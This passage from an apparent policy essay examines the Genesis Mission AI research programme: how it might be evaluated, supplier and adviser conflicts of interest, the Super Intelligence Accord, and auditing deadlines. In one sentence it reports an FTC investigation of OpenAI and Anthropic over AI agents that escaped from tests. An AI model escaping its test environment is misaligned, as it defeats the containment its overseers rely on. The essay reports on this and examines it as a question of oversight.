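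The department would then have to show how much of any improvement came from Genesis. Scientists everywhere can buy AI tools, and many would have done so without a national programme. The 4,700 or so rejected applications could help an evaluator estimate the programme's effect, because researchers who narrowly missed an award are probably similar to those who narrowly won one. The evaluator could compare what the two groups achieve over the next few years. Few of the older programmes had such a good way to estimate what would have happened without them.

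So far the department itself is responsible for reporting progress. It must send the president an annual report on the platform and how well its research partners are connected, according to Morrison Foerster's *Executive Order Establishes “Genesis Mission” to Accelerate AI-Driven Scientific Discovery*. Holland & Knight (2025), another law firm, adds that the reports will cover scientific advances and the results of partnerships. The Human Brain Project chose its own performance indicators and exceeded most of them, which is a reason to treat a favourable report from the department with some caution.

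Some of the narrower goals are easier to check. One is to make nuclear projects at least twice as fast and cut operating costs by more than half. Another is to make decisions about the electricity grid 20 to 100 times faster. But IFP counted 26 challenges, many without clear numbers, and noted that the Manhattan Project had one goal. It wants the department to choose a handful and state what each should achieve. Genesis would then have measurable end points, as the successful programmes did, but reaching them would not prove that American science had become twice as productive.

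### Suppliers, advisers and award winners

Capture in the Human Brain Project began with scientists who both ran the project and divided up its money. In Genesis, officials instead make the awards after a merit review, and companies lead only 7 percent of the first 278 projects. Companies are more likely to influence Genesis through the equipment, models and advice they provide.

Chip companies are partners in the Department of Energy's new AI supercomputers. A presentation by the department (2026) lists AMD as the partner for Lux, and Oracle and Nvidia as the partners for Equinox and Solstice. Equinox will have 10,000 Nvidia chips and Solstice 100,000, according to NVIDIA's *Powering the Next American Century*. Energy Secretary Chris Wright has praised Genesis for faster and more flexible deals with industry (GovCIO Media). Such deals can save years, but they may leave less time to compare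 rival offers.

AI companies provide the models. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI among the organisations that signed agreements with the department. A later department list of partners leaves out Anthropic without giving a reason.

Wilkinson reported that by November companies had promised Genesis $2.5 billion in computing, access to models and other help. Google's part included $40 million in cloud credits and tokens, the units companies use to charge for models. The total may overstate the gift if companies value their services at the normal price, because supplying them costs less. Free credits can also be good marketing, since a laboratory that spends three years building its methods around one company's model may find it expensive to change when the credits run out.

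The department has said that what its partners produce for Genesis will be "architecture-agnostic", which should mean it does not depend on one maker's chips. That would avoid the problem with ICOT's software, which ran properly only on special machines. It gives less protection against dependence on a particular company's model.

The same companies are well represented among the president's advisers. In March 2026 Trump named 13 members of his science and technology council, and Scientific American's *There’s a glaring hole in the president’s new science and tech council* found only one university researcher among them. The members include the heads of Nvidia and AMD and the chairman of Oracle, whose companies are partners in the three supercomputers. Another is Bob Mumgaard, chief executive of Commonwealth Fusion Systems (Fortune, 2026). In October his company won the lead role in one of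 the 12 large Genesis awards, to build a computer model of its experimental fusion machine.

This overlap is public record, but nobody has shown that council members influenced a contract or an award. The council advises the president and does not choose projects. Commonwealth Fusion Systems was also an obvious candidate, because it is building one of the most advanced fusion machines in the country.

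R&D World quotes Jennifer Jones of the Union of Concerned Scientists, who called the council rife with conflicts of interest and noted that Google, Meta and Nvidia had each given $1 million to Trump's inauguration. President Biden's council also included AMD's chief executive and Nvidia's chief scientist, but 20 of its 30 members belonged to the National Academies, the country's leading scientific societies, and could more easily have challenged a company's claims.

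General ethics law makes it a crime for federal officials to take part in decisions that affect their own financial interests, although agencies can exempt advisers whose help they consider important enough. The order creating Genesis requires rules on intellectual property, cybersecurity and the vetting of partners, which protect data and trade secrets, but it appears to add nothing on advisers whose companies sell to the programme. The department could fill much of this gap by publishing which advisers and reviewers stepped aside from which decisions.

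Politicians could gain more control too. A proposed White House rule would let political appointees, instead of scientific reviewers, choose which research gets federal money, according to Kovac. Kratsios said the change was needed because too few grants supported groundbreaking ideas. The rule would also remove one of the main protections against officials rewarding supporters or favoured companies.

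### Supervising companies instead of competing with them

A government can also let companies build AI and supervise them. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a weak version of this. Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon attended but declined to sign. The accord was one page long and had no penalties or timetable, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026).

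The Super Intelligence Force coordinates the government's dealings with AI companies, the public and operators of critical infrastructure. Its four leaders are Jay Clayton, the intelligence director; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief; and Scott Kupor, the federal personnel director. They report to Trump and his chief of staff. Congress has given the Force no legal authority or budget, so it cannot inspect a laboratory or stop a training run.

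Its leaders do have powers in their other jobs. Ferguson's agency can demand documents from companies and sue them for deceiving consumers, and it is already investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that escaped from tests. This gives companies a reason to cooperate with the Force, but it also means Ferguson has to work with two companies that he may later sue. Kupor came to government from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with large investments in AI. Its co-founder Marc Andreessen sits on the science council. Kupor's career is another close connection between the supervisors and the industry, though it is not evidence of bias.

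The Accord got its first deadlines in December. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that the six companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

This may not be enough, because an auditor that depends on a client's fees has a reason to overlook the client's faults. Congress created a board to inspect accounting firms for this reason after the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, but the Accord has no such board. The deadlines could still have some legal effect, because the FTC has often treated a company's broken public promise as a deceptive practice. A company might face a case if it announced an audit and then avoided it, but probably not if it passed a weak one.

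Supervision costs very little compared with building frontier models, but it requires experts who understand the models, and companies can pay them far more than the government does. According to AIP, Chris Fall resigned in July after only three months as head of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main office for testing AI models.

### Two readings of the private lead

One view is that the scale of private spending makes the old record largely irrelevant. Japan's trade ministry had to choose a technology ten years ahead because nobody was selling what it wanted, whereas a government can now compare working models and buy the best. If it chooses badly, it can switch with little effect on the field. A failed Genesis Mission would not hold back American AI as DARPA's cuts did in the 1970s. Companies also train many of the people and build many of the tools that used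 to be the main spillovers of public programmes.

This argument is mostly right about forecasting and money. Equinox will use the same chips and software as commercial data centres, so the department is not repeating DARPA's purchase of special machines for a few researchers. The argument is weaker for research that companies neglect, because the government would still have to judge which ideas were worth funding, as it did in the 1980s.

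The other view is that the scale of private AI companies makes the government's dependence on insiders more dangerous. In 1983 Congress relied on forecasts of Japanese AI from researchers who wanted grants. Officials now rely on a few companies for chips, models and much of their knowledge of what those models can do. Google, Nvidia and OpenAI have signed the Accord and are partners in Genesis. If government laboratories came to need one company's model for work on nuclear security, officials might hesitate to order that company to stop training the model's successor.

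That has not happened as far as outsiders know, and competition between suppliers makes it less likely. But the European neuroscientists who revolted against the Human Brain Project in 2014 could study its plans and refuse its money. Outsiders have much less information about frontier models, and many university scientists need the companies' computing, which makes it harder for them to threaten a boycott.

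The old record seems more relevant on this point than before. With a large private industry, the government does not have to invent the technology, but it still has to judge it. IFP recommends that the department hire full-time staff who understand both the science and the contracts. Without them, the department, which works with about 70 outside organisations, would have to trust its suppliers' opinions of their own products.
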